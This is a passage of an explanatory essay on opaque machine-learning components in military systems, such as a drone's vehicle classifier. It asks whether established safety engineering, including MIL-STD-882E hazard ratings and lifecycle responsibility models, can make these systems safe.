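# Opaque AI in military systems and whether established engineering processes can make it safe

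## What makes a military AI system opaque?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human perception or judgement. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, finds it in recruitment, training, logistics, equipment maintenance, surveillance and targeting. An AI-enabled system is a military system in which AI performs at least one function, and the term includes the surrounding hardware, ordinary software and human users. Many such systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A system is opaque, or a "black box", when the people who need to follow how it gets from input to output cannot do so.

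In an invented but ordinary case, a surveillance drone films a road. A learned component on board, the vehicle classifier, labels each passing vehicle as a military truck, a civilian truck or a car. It sends each label, with a confidence figure, to a decision-support system, which is software that gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations but does not act itself. The label appears on a map next to radio intercepts and patrol reports. A commander uses the map to decide whether to watch the vehicle, stop it or attack it.

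Real systems come close to this. The US military's Project Maven uses machine learning to pick out objects of interest in drone footage, as Nicholas Carroll describes in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data.

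### How a learned component gets its behaviour

A programmer could try to write the vehicle classifier by hand, for example with a rule that labels a vehicle a military truck if it is longer than six metres and has a canvas cover. This would work badly, but anyone could read the rule and see why it mislabels a market trader's lorry.

Training puts arithmetic in the place of the rule. The developers collect thousands of aerial pictures, and people label each one. Inside the computer a picture is a grid of numbers. A neural network, the usual type of model for image recognition, multiplies those numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple fixed function and repeats the procedure in layer after layer. At the end comes one score for each label. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. The training program measures how far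 the scores lie from the human label and corrects every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error would grow if only that weight increased. Subtracting a small multiple of the slope from the weight therefore reduces the error. The program goes through the collection many times until the error stops falling. Then the developers freeze the weights.

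The last step turns the scores into percentages. Suppose a truck drives past and the scores are 4.0 for military truck, 0.7 for civilian truck and 0 for car. The usual method raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.0 and 1.0, and divides each result by the total, 57.6. The commander's screen then shows "military truck, 95%". This percentage is a rescaled score, and the commander can use it to judge how often the classifier is right only if somebody has checked, on pictures like this one, that labels with a 95% score are correct about 95% of the time. The percentages also always add up to 100, so the classifier has to label even a combine harvester as a truck or a car.

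An engineer who opens the program finds code for multiplying and adding. The weights, often millions of them, make it a vehicle classifier, and with other weights the same code would sort cats from dogs. The engineer can read every weight, but no single one stands for "canvas cover" or "six wheels". There is no line of the form "if X then do Y", as Carroll puts it in The Forge. The engineer can find the output for any one picture by running the program on it, but cannot in general work out from the weights the output for all pictures of, say, trucks in snow.

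Training also stores in the weights any pattern that lowers the error, even if it has nothing to do with trucks. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched, says that machine-learning models pick up correlations and not causal structure. If most military trucks in the collection stood on dirt tracks and most civilian ones on tarmac, the label may depend on the road surface. Test pictures from the same collection would not reveal this. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises this as a legal concern in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He warns that a system may reach right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later lead to a disastrously wrong one.

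### Three sources of opacity, and what the military adds

In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. An organisation may keep a model's workings secret, the user may lack the technical knowledge to understand them, or the model's size and mathematical form may prevent even an expert with full access from translating them into human reasons. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone proposes expert interpretation where knowledge is missing, and partial disclosure (of input data, error rates and test results) where the model is too complex for a full explanation. Cofone considers secrecy a policy decision that its makers should have to defend.

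Writers disagree about how deep the third source goes. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent engineer may be unable to understand it because it has too many weights and connections, or because the supplier retrains it every few weeks and each review is out of date before it is finished. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, though they point out that small models and hand-written rule systems can be quite transparent. Their claim about opacity in practice is hard to dispute, but their claim about opacity in principle is less secure, because some of their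 reasons depend on what people have not yet worked out, and Boothby expects progress in explainability to make these systems less opaque.

Military use greatly increases the first source of opacity. States classify their systems, and the American legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, describes the result as one black box inside another, with a model that its users cannot follow inside a national security apparatus that outsiders cannot examine. Suppliers also have trade secrets. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, relays the warning that companies may resist sharing their data or algorithms even with the government that is paying for them, and that government lawyers will struggle to trace training data when a private contractor did the training. The AI Now Institute's *Safety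 and War* describes companies as becoming more secretive about the data behind the base models that military users also rely on.

Some of this secrecy is better justified than secrecy about civilian systems. Cofone is sceptical of the argument that people will game a system once they know its criteria. They can do so only if they can change what the system measures, the change is easy, and it isn't a real improvement. A borrower who pays on time for years to raise a credit score has become a better borrower. But an enemy who learns that the drone's classifier depends on the outline of the cargo bed can alter that outline in an afternoon with some planks and a tarpaulin, which meets all three conditions. Marijan likewise warns that openness can show an adversary how to poison data or interfere with a system. These risks justify hiding the criteria from the enemy, but not a supplier hiding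 error rates from the army's own testers.

### Unpredictable, unreliable, complex

People often use "opaque" loosely to mean other faults. GC REAIM lists opacity, unpredictable outputs and brittleness (poor performance on inputs unlike the training data) as separate limitations with separate causes, and *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats predictability and understandability as two properties. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a system is predictable if it is possible to anticipate how well and how safely it will perform. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, a definition that *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, takes from an international standard. Complexity depends on how many parts a system has and how they interact.

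Opacity, unpredictability, unreliability and complexity can each occur without the others. Suppose a supplier sells the army a sealed road sensor that sounds an alarm when anything heavier than three tonnes drives over it, but does not disclose the rule. The sensor is opaque to the buyer, but it is simple and rarely fails, and after a month the soldiers know exactly when it will go off. An officer who rolls a die each morning to choose among six patrol routes is using an unpredictable method, but it is easy to understand and does its job of keeping the enemy guessing. The hand-written rule about canvas covers is unreliable, but it is short and legible, and its errors are easy to predict. An airliner is very complex, but engineers can trace a fault through its documented parts, pilots know how it will handle, and it seldom fails.

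Autonomy is another distinct property. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, gives the example of close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend against missiles. They can select and engage a target without human intervention, mainly based on its speed and heading, and they need no AI to do so. Wood concludes that combatants need such a weapon to be predictable, so that they know when it will work and when it won't.

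If that is right, opacity does harm mainly by removing one way to foresee failure. A commander could use an opaque classifier that was known to fail in snow, and would ignore it in snow. An overall accuracy figure does not identify such conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the best computer vision algorithm of the time was 97.0 percent correct, but neither that figure nor the algorithm's weights show which 3 percent of pictures it gets wrong.

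### Opaque to whom?

The same drone classifier is opaque to different people in different degrees, and it prevents them from doing different things.

Even its developers, who have the code, the weights and the training pictures, cannot point to the part of the model that mistook a school bus for a military truck, so they cannot repair only that part. They can add pictures of buses and train the model again, but this shifts many weights at once and may change the output for vehicles it had classified correctly. They also cannot rule out a given mistake by inspecting the model, although they could with the canvas-cover rule.

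Testers often work outside the company and may get only the finished model. They can count right and wrong labels, but if they can't see how the model produces a label, they can't tell whether it identified a truck by its shape or by the dirt under it. GC REAIM notes that opacity can also conceal tampering with the training data. In a Lieber Institute article, Boothby asks testers to list every factor that can make a system go wrong and to test each one, which is hard to do when they can't see what the output depends on.

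The commander has a label, a percentage and perhaps the video. The opacity matters less if the commander can check the output by other means. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees that he has no weapon, and catches the error. The commander cannot so easily check a lorry under a tarpaulin two kilometres away. The commander may know that the enemy began moving supplies in civilian lorries last week, but cannot tell whether this undermines the label, because nobody can tell what the system based it on.

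After an attack on the wrong vehicle, an investigator with good records can see which picture went into the model and which label came out, and can run the model again to reproduce the mistake, but may still not learn why it happened. Boothby sees this difficulty in explaining mistakes as the main difference from human error, which others can identify, understand and learn from, whereas with AI this may not be possible in time, or at all. Secrecy adds to the difficulty for people overseeing these systems from outside. Patel, citing Deeks, writes that members of the US Congress may not learn what made an AI-powered weapon fail, or whether intelligence officials used AI to produce a key report, and so may not know which incidents to look into.

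### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

Laws, contracts and military principles call for the opposite of opacity, using three terms that not everyone defines the same way. Transparency is the broadest. In arms control, it means that governments release information they hold. In computer science, it means that someone can look inside the model. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which is what a military's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency, which is what allies, rivals or the public can know. Armed forces are more willing to promise internal transparency.

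Under NIST's definitions, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached its output, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the output means to the user. For the drone, transparency would be a record that a certain version of the classifier, trained on certain pictures, received a certain frame and returned "military truck, 95%". Explainability would be an account of the mechanism, such as which patches of the image raised the score and by how much. Interpretability would let the commander understand that the vehicle resembles those that people had labelled as military trucks, which does not establish that enemy soldiers are driving it.

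Other sources define explainability and interpretability differently. In the technical literature that Marijan summarises, interpretability means the operators' understanding of how a model functions and of the reasoning behind its decisions, which includes much of what NIST calls explainability. A contract that only requires an "interpretable" system could therefore impose quite different obligations on a supplier, depending on the definition used. NIST's definitions are easier to apply, though the institute is now revising the framework that contains them. NIST also cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is.

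There is disagreement about what this means for military engineering. Some conclude that opaque systems need new ways of securing safety and responsibility. Others, including Assaad and Hepworth (2025) in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, argue that systems engineering, the discipline of designing, integrating and managing a system from first plan to retirement, already handles complex systems and can be applied to opaque ones. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* takes a middle position, arguing that the old practices work for conventional weapons but need amending for AI, especially in testing and in showing that a weapon is lawful.

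## Why might established engineering processes already be enough?

The vehicle classifier is the only opaque part of the surveillance drone. Whether a wrong label gets anyone killed also depends on the camera, the map, the patrol reports, the commander and the rules for attacking a vehicle. Systems engineers work on all of these together and have methods for keeping a whole system safe when they cannot be sure of every part.

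### A system includes its people

Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, and Hepworth, an Australian Army officer who directs the army's robotics office, define a system as a composition of multiple parts. Some of a system's behaviour arises only when its parts interact, and systems engineers call this behaviour emergent.

Suppose the drone's classifier relabels every vehicle once a second, but the commander's map refreshes once a minute. A military truck turns off the road, a farmer's lorry takes its place, and for half a minute the map shows a military truck where the farmer is driving. The classifier and the map have both worked as their makers intended. An engineer could find this danger only by looking at the two together, but could remove it by changing the map, without understanding the classifier's weights.

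Assaad and Hepworth give the example of an aircraft. It cannot operate without designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots, so they count all of these people as part of the system. A pilot can rely on a wing without being able to calculate its strength, because a designer calculated it, a regulator checked the calculation and a maintainer recently inspected the wing for cracks. By the same reasoning, a commander might rely on a classifier without understanding how it works, as long as other people in the system have done their jobs.

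Engineers have written this approach down in standards. The general one, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), describes a common set of processes for the lifecycle of any human-made system, from first plan to retirement. A companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), turns those processes into detailed requirements for defence projects, from planning and purchase to modification and upkeep. The US military also has its own safety standard, which is specific enough to try out on the drone.

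### How MIL-STD-882E rates a hazard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard for system safety, the practice of finding hazards, rating their risk and reducing it before and during use. The standard was first issued in 1969, and Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, calls it the system safety "bible" of American defence procurement.

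The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, remains in force with one amendment. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the department issued Change 1 in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm. They add that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow if the department's standardisation council approved a revision. The Air Force (2026) still referred to MIL-STD-882E in a supplement to its safety rules dated 1 May 2026. The categories and matrices described below come from the 2012 text.

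A hazard, in the standard's vocabulary, is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or loss. Engineers list the hazards and put each one in a severity category:

- Catastrophic (1) covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, and losses of $10 million or more.
- Critical (2) covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million.
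- Marginal (3) covers injuries or illness that cost at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, and losses from $100,000 up to $1 million.
- Negligible (4) covers anything less.

They then choose a probability level: Frequent (A), Probable (B), Occasional (C), Remote (D), Improbable (E) or Eliminated (F). Improbable generally means a chance below one in a million. Engineers may use Eliminated only for a hazard that no longer exists, and no amount of training or warning can lower a hazard to that level.

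The drone's battery shows how the two ratings combine. It could catch fire and kill a technician, so the severity is Catastrophic. If records from many identical batteries suggest that a fire is unlikely but possible during the life of one drone, the probability is Remote. In the standard's risk matrix, that combination is a Serious risk. A stronger casing might bring the probability down to Improbable and the risk down to Medium, the lowest rating a Catastrophic hazard can have.

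Engineers must look for remedies in a fixed order, from the most effective to the least. They first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing another design. If they cannot, they alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt it, then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards.

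This order already gives the drone's engineers several options. They could restrict the classifier to roads where civilians do not drive, fit a lock that blocks an attack until a different kind of sensor confirms the label, or show a warning when the picture is too dark. Telling the commander to treat the label with caution would not be enough by itself, because the hazard can kill people.

When the engineers have done what they can, an official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk in writing before anyone is exposed to it. For a Serious or High risk, a representative of the users must formally agree first. The programme office maintains the list of hazards after the system enters service. If accident reports or user feedback reveal a higher risk than expected, an official must accept the new risk.

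### Why software gets a different scale

The battery's rating depended on a failure rate. The Department of Defense standard drops that approach for software, because determining the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". A laboratory can count how many batteries fail in a year because they wear out one by one, but copies of a program do not wear out. If one copy contains a bug, they all do, and the bug stays harmless until a particular input triggers it.

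So engineers replace probability with control. They ask how much harm the software could contribute to, and how much could stand between its mistake and that harm. The result is a number called the software criticality index, which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5, for software that has no bearing on safety:

| How much control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
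|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it controls hardware, and nothing can be relied on to catch a mistake in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete its commands, and there are independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: it gives an operator information for a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
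| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is how much analysis and testing the software must go through. At index 4, the programme must carry out safety-specific testing. At index 3, that testing must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the requirements (what the software has to do) and the architecture (how its main parts fit together). Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

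The ideas in the software section of MIL-STD-882E were not new in 2012. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a defence industry conference presentation about the standard, traces the section to a 2010 Pentagon handbook and to NATO guidance on computers in munitions.

### The drone as adviser and as trigger

In its original role, the vehicle classifier advises a commander. A wrong label could lead the commander to attack a farmer's lorry, or to let through an enemy truck that later kills soldiers. Either mistake can kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic.

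The more reasonable reading is that the farmer's death in the attack on the lorry counts as a mishap, which means unintentional harm. The commander fires on purpose but does not intend to kill a farmer. The standard also requires engineers to consider harm to the public when they look for hazards, and the 2023 amendment came out of a plan to protect civilians.

At first sight, the adviser belongs in control category 4, because it gives an operator information for making a decision. With Catastrophic severity, the index is 3. The engineers must analyse the requirements and architecture and test in depth, but they need not analyse the detailed design or the code.

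The definitions make this less certain. Category 4 covers information of a "safety-related" nature, and elsewhere the standard uses that term only for Marginal and Negligible consequences. Information that lives depend on is "safety-critical", a term that appears in category 3 along with "used to make critical decisions". An assessor who takes the definitions literally would therefore choose category 3 and arrive at index 2, which adds the analysis of the design. But the matrix has a cell for category 4 with Catastrophic severity, so an assessor could also argue for the lighter rating.

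Category 3 applies only if the system includes several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. The radio intercepts and patrol reports on the commander's map might qualify, provided they are available and do not depend on the classifier. On a night with no patrols and no radio traffic, the commander has only the label, so the system does not meet this requirement. If the label is an alarm at a checkpoint, where soldiers must carry out a set drill at once to prevent deaths, it fits category 2, which also covers displays that require an immediate, predetermined response, and the index is 1. The same advice from the same model can therefore justify three different levels of rigor, depending on what other information the commander has and how much time there is.

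Now suppose the army connects the classifier to an armed drone, which fires at any vehicle that scores 95 percent or more as a military truck. If nothing can stop a wrong shot in time, the control category is 1 and the index is 1. Adding a thirty-second delay, during which an independent safety mechanism can cancel the shot, moves the software to category 2. The index stays at 1, because both categories have an index of 1 when the mishap could be fatal. To reach index 2, the army would have to make a person complete each firing command and also install redundant safeguards.

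If the adviser started at index 3, changing it to a trigger adds two tasks, analyzing the design and analyzing the code. The model's weights are unchanged, but the engineers have more work because there is now less to stop a wrong label from causing a death.

A programme may still leave tasks out. If it skips any of the work required at index 1, the programme manager must record a High risk, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Skipped work counts as a Serious risk at index 2 and a Medium risk at index 3. The users' representative must agree to Serious and High risks but not to Medium ones, so the disputed choice between categories 3 and 4 for the adviser determines whether the soldiers who will depend on the label get a formal say when the programme skips part of the analysis.

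### The argument from what engineers already do

The best reason to think these processes can cope with AI is that they never assumed engineers could predict how often software would fail. People who call for new methods often point out that nobody can say how likely a neural network is to go wrong on its next input. The standard already assumes the same about ordinary software, and its procedure works without a failure probability.

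The procedure, as written, also covers learned components. The Department of Defense standard defines software as computer instructions and computer data, which includes both the multiply-and-add code and the weights. It defines a system as including personnel and data, so the commander and the training pictures are also part of the system. The acquisition reference site AcqNotes lists AI and autonomy among the sources of hazard that engineers must assess within this process.

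Engineers also don't need to understand how the classifier works to rate it. They need to know what harm a wrong label could cause and what could prevent that harm, and they can determine both without examining the model's internals. This makes the rating useful even before the classifier is trained. If a planned weapon would reach index 1, an engineer can recommend keeping the classifier in an advisory role while the design is still easy to change.

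Established engineering processes can also handle changes in how a system is used. Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey, writing for Perry World House, note that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting, a drift they call "intention creep". Under MIL-STD-882E, the programme office must watch for changes in users, software and missions, and engineers should reassess the control category of older software when it becomes part of a larger network. If the army followed the standard, it could not change the drone's AI from advising to firing and still rely on the original safety assessment.

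Assaad and Dorsey also reject the view that modern AI is too complex for the old practices. They say developers of military AI have often been in a hurry to deliver and have not used systems engineering at all. If so, harm from a system built this way is little evidence of whether the processes work, because its developers didn't apply them.

These are good arguments for using the standard, and they show that engineers can handle much of the danger from an opaque component without understanding how it works inside. They are weaker as arguments that the standard is enough. A hand-written rule and a neural network get the same index if they have the same job, because the index does not depend on whether anyone can understand the software. The index therefore sets how much analysis is required, on the assumption that engineers can do it. The clearest problem is code analysis, which is required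 for a weapon trigger, because the classifier's code would look the same whichever vehicles it confused.

The severity scale is also coarse for military use. One death and a hundred deaths are both Catastrophic, although a commander deciding whether to attack would treat a lone driver and a full bus very differently. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that MIL-STD-882E gives engineers little guidance on which specific measures suit which level of risk, and draws on a car-industry safety standard for more detail.

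### Four stages, three activities and a name for each task

MIL-STD-882E is mainly about hazards, while Assaad and Hepworth's 2025 note deals with responsibility and applies the lifecycle approach directly to AI. They wrote it for a series of expert notes published by GC REAIM, the commission on military AI, but the commission as a whole does not endorse its contents.

Their model is a simplified version of IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), which a research group at the engineering association IEEE drew up for autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. Its purpose is to identify the technical points that matter for meeting legal requirements, to guide ethical discussion, and to establish which humans are responsible at each point in a system's life. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide for people who make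 and use military AI, lists the framework's nine stages:

1. Preparation, before anyone develops the system
2. Research and development
3. Procurement
4. Test, evaluation, verification and validation
5. Training people and fitting the system to them
6. Weighing political and strategic questions
7. Command and control at the operational level
8. Use in tactical situations
9. A review, after which the system is reused or retired

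Stage four is usually abbreviated as TEVV. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. The framework also has five activities repeated throughout the lifecycle: evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns; passing on responsibility and knowledge; attending to training and the human side of the system; carrying out TEVV along with monitoring, updates and maintenance; and assessing risks.

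Assaad and Hepworth reduce the nine stages to four (plan, design, develop and deploy) and keep three of the five activities: evaluating legal, regulatory and policy requirements; considering the human; and assessing risks. In the legal activity, they also change "ethical" to "regulatory" and "concerns" to "requirements" to suit their technical focus.

Somebody must be responsible for every activity in every stage, and the project must record who. With four stages and three activities, that makes at least twelve assignments. The people involved also keep records and logs and document key decisions, so that an auditor can later reconstruct what they did.

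Assaad and Hepworth apply the model to a hypothetical command-and-control system, which a commander uses to direct drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and crewed vehicles. Before a mission, the system helps the commander compare courses of action. During the mission, autonomous and human team-mates confirm each possible threat with one another, and the commander then receives a human assessment of it. The commander checks the threat, with a human-led legal review, and decides whether it deserves priority. The system then proposes actions. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action. After an authorised action, it sends an autonomous team to check the result.

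In the planning stage, the project's staff decide what the system may and may not do and what role the commander will have. They identify the laws that apply, and may turn to technical standards where no law exists yet. They work out who needs training, including the commander, maintainers and developers, and draw up a first list of risks.

The design stage covers the vehicles one by one. Rules for aircraft may conflict with rules for ground vehicles, and a requirement for one vehicle may create work on another, so the legal evaluation also has to cover the connections between vehicles. This stage includes specifying the training for each vehicle and for the combined system, and adding the technical risks to the list.

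The development stage covers building the system and its test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Assaad and Hepworth ask for tests of each vehicle and of the whole network, because a vehicle that works alone may fail when connected to the others. They also include the commander and other operators in what is tested, in both simulated and real trials. These trials have to show that the operators' training works, and a course certificate is not enough. The risk list is then revised again to account for whatever the tests failed to establish.

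Deployment covers operation and maintenance, which different teams may handle. Staff assess the risks of each deployment environment. They also maintain the software, which may mean updating its data and recertifying the model when the data it meets in use have drifted from its training data. This is one of the few places where the note deals with something specific to learned components.

The simplification makes the scheme easier to use but weakens its provision for testing after deployment. In the IEEE framework, TEVV is both a stage and a recurring activity, so testing continues throughout the system's life. Assaad and Hepworth place it within development. They mention re-certification, which brings back some testing after deployment, but they don't name a recurring task that would make someone responsible for it. An army that followed the twelve assignments exactly could put people in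 charge of legal requirements, training and risk during deployment without making anyone responsible for retesting the classifier when winter comes.

The IEEE framework also may not be a systems engineering lifecycle at all. The AutoPractices Project uses the nine stages to find the points where people can exercise judgement, and explicitly distinguishes them from systems engineering lifecycles. The stages need not occur in order. Assaad and Dorsey maintain that the four engineering stages still contain all nine. That is easy to accept for procurement or tactical use, but political and strategic considerations fit less comfortably into a sequence that starts by defining the system's scope.

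### Who decided, and how the model will behave

Suppose the army follows this lifecycle with the vehicle classifier, and in January a commander attacks a farmer's lorry because the classifier mislabelled it. The records show that the planning team approved the classifier for use from April to October. The testers recorded that they had tried it only on summer pictures. In December an officer extended its use into winter without ordering new tests. An investigator can use these records to identify the decision that put the farmer at risk, who made it and what that person knew.

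Many accidents involving opaque software would be easier to trace if someone had done this. Doing so also discourages officers from using the familiar excuse that a mysterious algorithm was to blame when their mistake was using it outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it.

But the records do not show why the classifier mistook that lorry for a military truck, or whether it will make the same mistake in fog next April, when its use is approved again. Assaad and Hepworth's definition does not require this. They call AI responsible when people have "developed and implemented [it] such that actions are traceable and accountable", and by actions they mean human ones, so the records need only cover what people did, not how the model reached its output. A classifier that confuses school buses with troop carriers would meet the definition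 as well as one that does not, if the same people had signed the same documents and the test pictures contained no buses.

The comparison with the aircraft has a similar limit. A pilot who cannot calculate the strength of a wing relies on a designer who can, and good organisation gets the designer's knowledge to where it is needed. If a model is opaque even to its developers, nobody has the corresponding knowledge, and dividing the work among more people will not produce it. Test evidence about how the model behaves may be a substitute. Whether the established processes are enough for opaque AI depends heavily on how good a substitute it can be.

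Assaad and Hepworth also exclude ethics because they consider it too broad and subjective to define in this context, though they acknowledge that a complete account of responsible military AI needs it. The omission keeps the model practical, but it lets a project complete all twelve tasks without anyone having to ask whether the army should build the system.

The command-and-control case is hypothetical and comes with no test results. It shows that the tasks make sense for a complicated AI-enabled system and that a project team could carry them out, but it does not demonstrate the model's effectiveness, although Assaad and Hepworth say it does. To show effectiveness, someone would have to compare projects that used the model with projects that did not, or hide a fault in a classifier, such as a dependence on dirt tracks, and see whether a team working through the twelve tasks found it. *Managing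 the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, has the same limitation. It offers a structured way to write, trace and validate requirements for what an autonomous underwater vehicle should and should not do, but the study is qualitative and draws on reports, guidance and earlier studies.

In their note, Assaad and Hepworth conclude only that existing principles "minimise the need" for new processes, which leaves room for some. Assaad has since moved further in that direction. In the Perry World House article, she and Dorsey want developers to build in explainability and auditability from the design stage, and they consider black-box models whose reasoning nobody can examine ill-suited to military decisions. If they are right, some systems should fail at the design stage however well their makers document them.

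In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026) defend the engineering lifecycle as a form of governance that already covers a system's whole life. But they argue that military AI raises questions of human control, agency and moral responsibility that span the stages, and that these do not currently get the continuous attention they need. They would first ask whether to use a system at all. They also warn that a lifecycle can become a checklist that looks like responsible governance but does little to restrain harmful uses. Their main remedy is still documentation, a familiar engineering practice, which they would extend to cover operating assumptions, known performance limits and records of how humans reviewed the output.

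Someone can support the lifecycle approach and still expect AI to remain opaque. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, urges the Pentagon to adopt a framework with essentially the same nine stages as IEEE's. Yet he describes the black box as a persistent feature of the technology, which engineers must address in design, testing and deployment but cannot permanently solve. He wants operators to know a system's operating envelope and the ways it can fail, and wants no advanced AI system to be used for the first time in combat. He also insists that the Pentagon prove, long before deployment, that such systems will perform as intended. In Assaad and Hepworth's scheme, that proof would have to come from the development stage, where their note places test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The note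 does not specify how many pictures of trucks in snow testers should collect, or how many mistakes would be acceptable.

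## Where do established processes lose their grip on a learned component?

Engineers who check ordinary software assume that someone has written down what the program must do, that each requirement can be traced to particular lines of code, and that tests can exercise those lines. They also assume that programmers can find and repair a fault without disturbing the rest of the program, and that soldiers use the version that passed the tests. The software behind the commander's map comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but the drone's vehicle classifier doesn't.

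### What counts as a military truck?

Verification compares a system with its specification. A route planner's specification can be exact, such as "return the shortest route to the village that avoids closed roads." The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Department of the Air Force, notes that engineers can prove a route-planning algorithm correct without much trouble, and contrasts it with a neural network that detects targets.

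The classifier's requirement would be something like "label military trucks as military trucks". The army needs to train a model because nobody can turn that requirement into conditions on a grid of numbers. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) makes this a test for US Navy safety engineers. If the developers' data include every case that will ever occur, ordinary code could do the job, but if the data are only a sample, the function needs special scrutiny.

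In practice, the labelled pictures take the place of a specification. They don't define what the classifier should do with any picture outside the collection, and they include whatever the labellers decided. If a farmer buys an old army lorry and keeps the green paint, one labeller might call it military because of its shape, and another might call it civilian because of the hay on the back. The classifier would be trained on either label as if it were correct.

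The army could instead write a statistical requirement, for example that the classifier must label 95 percent of an agreed set of test pictures correctly. Testers can check this, but it allows any 5 percent to be wrong, so a classifier that mislabels every school bus could pass. Adding separate targets for buses, snow and dusk helps, but there is no clear point at which the list is complete. Assaad and Dorsey, writing for Perry World House, consider it almost impossible to collect data that capture every aspect of a military environment. The National Academies describe deciding which requirements to test against as a fundamental and persistent challenge for AI.

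### Following a requirement into the code

The *JSSSEH Implementation Guide* (2018), a US military guide to software safety, tells engineers to trace each safety requirement to the design, the hazards and the finished implementation, and then analyse the code.

Suppose one requirement is that the system must never label a marked ambulance as a military truck. In a hand-written program, an engineer could point to the line that checks for a red cross, and a reviewer could confirm that the program always runs that check before labeling a vehicle as a military truck. In the learned classifier, tracing the requirement through the code leads only to a file of weights. The engineers could instead trace it to the ambulance pictures in the training collection, which would at least show that someone had considered ambulances. But more pictures only make the right label more likely. A separate check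 for red crosses would complete the trace on paper, but finding a red cross in a blurred picture is also a task for a learned component.

Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. A strict measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might label a vehicle a military truck if it is longer than six metres and has a canvas cover. Three tests are enough for this rule. A long vehicle with canvas should get the label, a long one without canvas should not, and neither should a short one with canvas. If the programmer forgot the canvas condition, the second test would reveal the mistake.

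The same measure is almost meaningless for the classifier. Its code multiplies, adds and applies a simple fixed function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The only decision in that part of the code is whether a sum is negative. One picture produces thousands of sums, some negative and some not, so it exercises both outcomes. A photograph of an empty field could therefore give complete coverage even if the classifier had never been tested on a picture of a truck.

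Nagy and colleagues write that some learned functions could in theory be tested on every possible input, but that the computing time makes this almost impossible even for small ones. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

### Repairs and new versions

If the map shows vehicles in the wrong grid square, a programmer can correct the coordinate conversion and retest the functions that use it. The hazard list in MIL-STD-882E suits this kind of repair because engineers record a remedy for each hazard and then verify that it works.

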